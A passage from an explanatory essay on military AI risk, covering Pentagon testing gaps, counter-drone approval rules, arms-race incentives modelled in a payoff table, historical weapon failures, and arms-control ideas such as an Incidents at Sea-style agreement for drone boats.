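It is too early to measure the strategy's effect on accidents. The GAO survey of ten AI projects, published in October, gives some idea of how well the older voluntary guidelines were working. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, KJZZ reports. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. Most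 of the projects had at least begun to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The survey does not show that the strategy caused these gaps, since the principles were never binding.

A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows the new approach more clearly. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Approvers must issue interim permission when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. A drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait that spring, so the last instruction is sensible. Interim permission is harder to judge, because a short test may miss a fault that appears once in several thousand friendly flights, and these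 weapons will often operate near friendly aircraft.

Testing may also become less independent. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then help decide whether these weapons were ready, even though it would have the most to gain from fielding them. The House had not included the proposal in its version of the bill.

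### An opponent who adapts

Enemies study weapons to find their weaknesses, so test results lose value faster in war than in civil aviation, where hazards such as storms do not adapt to the autopilot. An enemy might even want an accident. Gallego suggests that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. His letter gives no example of this.

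Commanders also fear being slower than their enemy. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine states that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) states that the American and Chinese governments both recognise the dangers of advanced AI, but each worries that holding back would help the other.

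Civil companies also compete. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus was selling a more efficient rival. But the same regulators could ground either company's aircraft, and neither company was trying to make the other's aircraft crash.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the U.S. Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the pursuit of military superiority makes accidents more likely. Militaries adopt complex systems before they understand them, and secrecy keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Rivals then copy each advance, so a country that takes a risk to get ahead soon faces similar risks from its rivals' systems. Danzig did not think keeping a human in the loop would be enough.

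A simple model shows how this can happen even if both governments are rational. Suppose a country that cuts its testing short has accidents that do 3 units of harm to itself and 3 to its rival. Getting ahead benefits the leader by 5 units and harms the other side by 5. If both cut testing short, neither gets ahead. The table gives the net harm to one country, with a negative number meaning a gain.

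| | Rival tests fully | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests fully | 0 | 8 |
| Country hurries | −2 | 6 |

The country is better off hurrying whether the rival waits (a loss of −2 instead of 0) or hurries (6 instead of 8). The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry and each loses 6, when both could have lost nothing by waiting.

By contrast, Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that armed forces avoid weapons they cannot trust, because an unreliable weapon endangers its own side. In the model, this would mean that a country loses more than 5 units from its own accidents. If it loses 6, testing fully is the better choice whatever the rival does.

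The disagreement is therefore partly about how harm from accidents compares with the advantage a government expects from speed. Secrecy can inflate the expected advantage. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that states which cannot see each other's military AI assume the worst and hurry to keep up. Self-interest is also a limited safeguard, because the country in the model ignores the 3 units of harm to its rival, or to any bystander, when it decides.

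There is some historical evidence for each side. The U.S. Army was cautious about Patriot's automatic mode at first, which fits Horowitz's argument, but it abandoned that caution during the Scud attacks of 1991.

Forces can also trust a bad weapon because they have not tested it properly. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. The Navy had kept its new magnetic trigger secret and had done very little live testing. Submarine captains wanted a reliable torpedo, but the Navy's ordnance bureau blamed the crews at first, and the main faults were not fixed until late 1943.

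Horowitz's argument is strongest for weapons that fail often and hurt their own side. Danzig's is more convincing when failures are rare or hurt other people, and in wartime, when the advantage of speed looks greatest.

### Agreements between states

If each side hurries because the other might, an agreement could help both, but each would want to know that the other was keeping it. Nuclear inspectors could measure physical objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable test can show what an AI system will do. A drone with a human in the loop may look the same as one without, and its owner could change the software after an inspection.

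States have therefore mostly made promises that nobody can check. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting and did not sign a treaty. Neither gave up much, since neither is known to want a machine making that decision. The commitment also doesn't cover AI in early warning, where a false alarm would start. Officials in both countries can still cite it against anyone who proposes an automatic launch system.

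More than 50 states have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, but Garcia notes that they face no penalty for ignoring it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have lasted longer and are more ambitious. An expert group has met since 2017, and in 2019 it endorsed principles such as human responsibility and respect for humanitarian law. Its latest mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The talks had produced no binding rule by July, when the UN secretary-general again called for a ban on "killer robots".

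The group decides by consensus, so one military power can block a text. At the UN General Assembly, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 165 supported one on military AI in 2024, with two against. Garcia thinks the talks could move to the Assembly, where they would need only a two-thirds majority, but might then lose the major military powers. A treaty without those powers would set a standard for other states, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, but would not restrain the forces most likely to start a flash war.

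Even a treaty that the major powers join needs a way to detect cheating. Kritski and Almeida credit pressure from governments, scientists and public health organisations with producing the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it but continued a secret weapons programme, which leaked anthrax at Sverdlovsk four years after the ban took effect.

### Incidents at Sea

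In the 1960s, U.S. and Soviet naval ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two governments promised that ships would keep clear of each other, would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and would signal their intentions. The navies also agreed to warn of dangerous exercises and to meet every year to discuss complaints.

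The agreement covered only behaviour that the other crew could see and photograph, so it needed no inspectors. It did not limit how many ships either side built or what was inside them. Naval officers handled complaints among themselves, without turning each one into a public dispute, and kept meeting through the tense early 1980s. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become less common, but the agreement did not end them. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

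Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Navies could agree on how close a drone boat may come to another country's ship, how it should signal that nobody is on board, and what it must do when a crew warns it away. Each side could check that the other follows the rules by watching its boats, without seeing their software. The rules would also make encounters between rival machines more predictable, which neither side can achieve by testing only its own. But the 1972 agreement relied on captains who could use their judgement and answer a radio call. A drone boat would need the rules in its program, and an officer on shore would have to answer radio calls for it quickly.

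In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After an event like the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, one government could use such a channel to explain an error before the other responds. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link, but when the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined.
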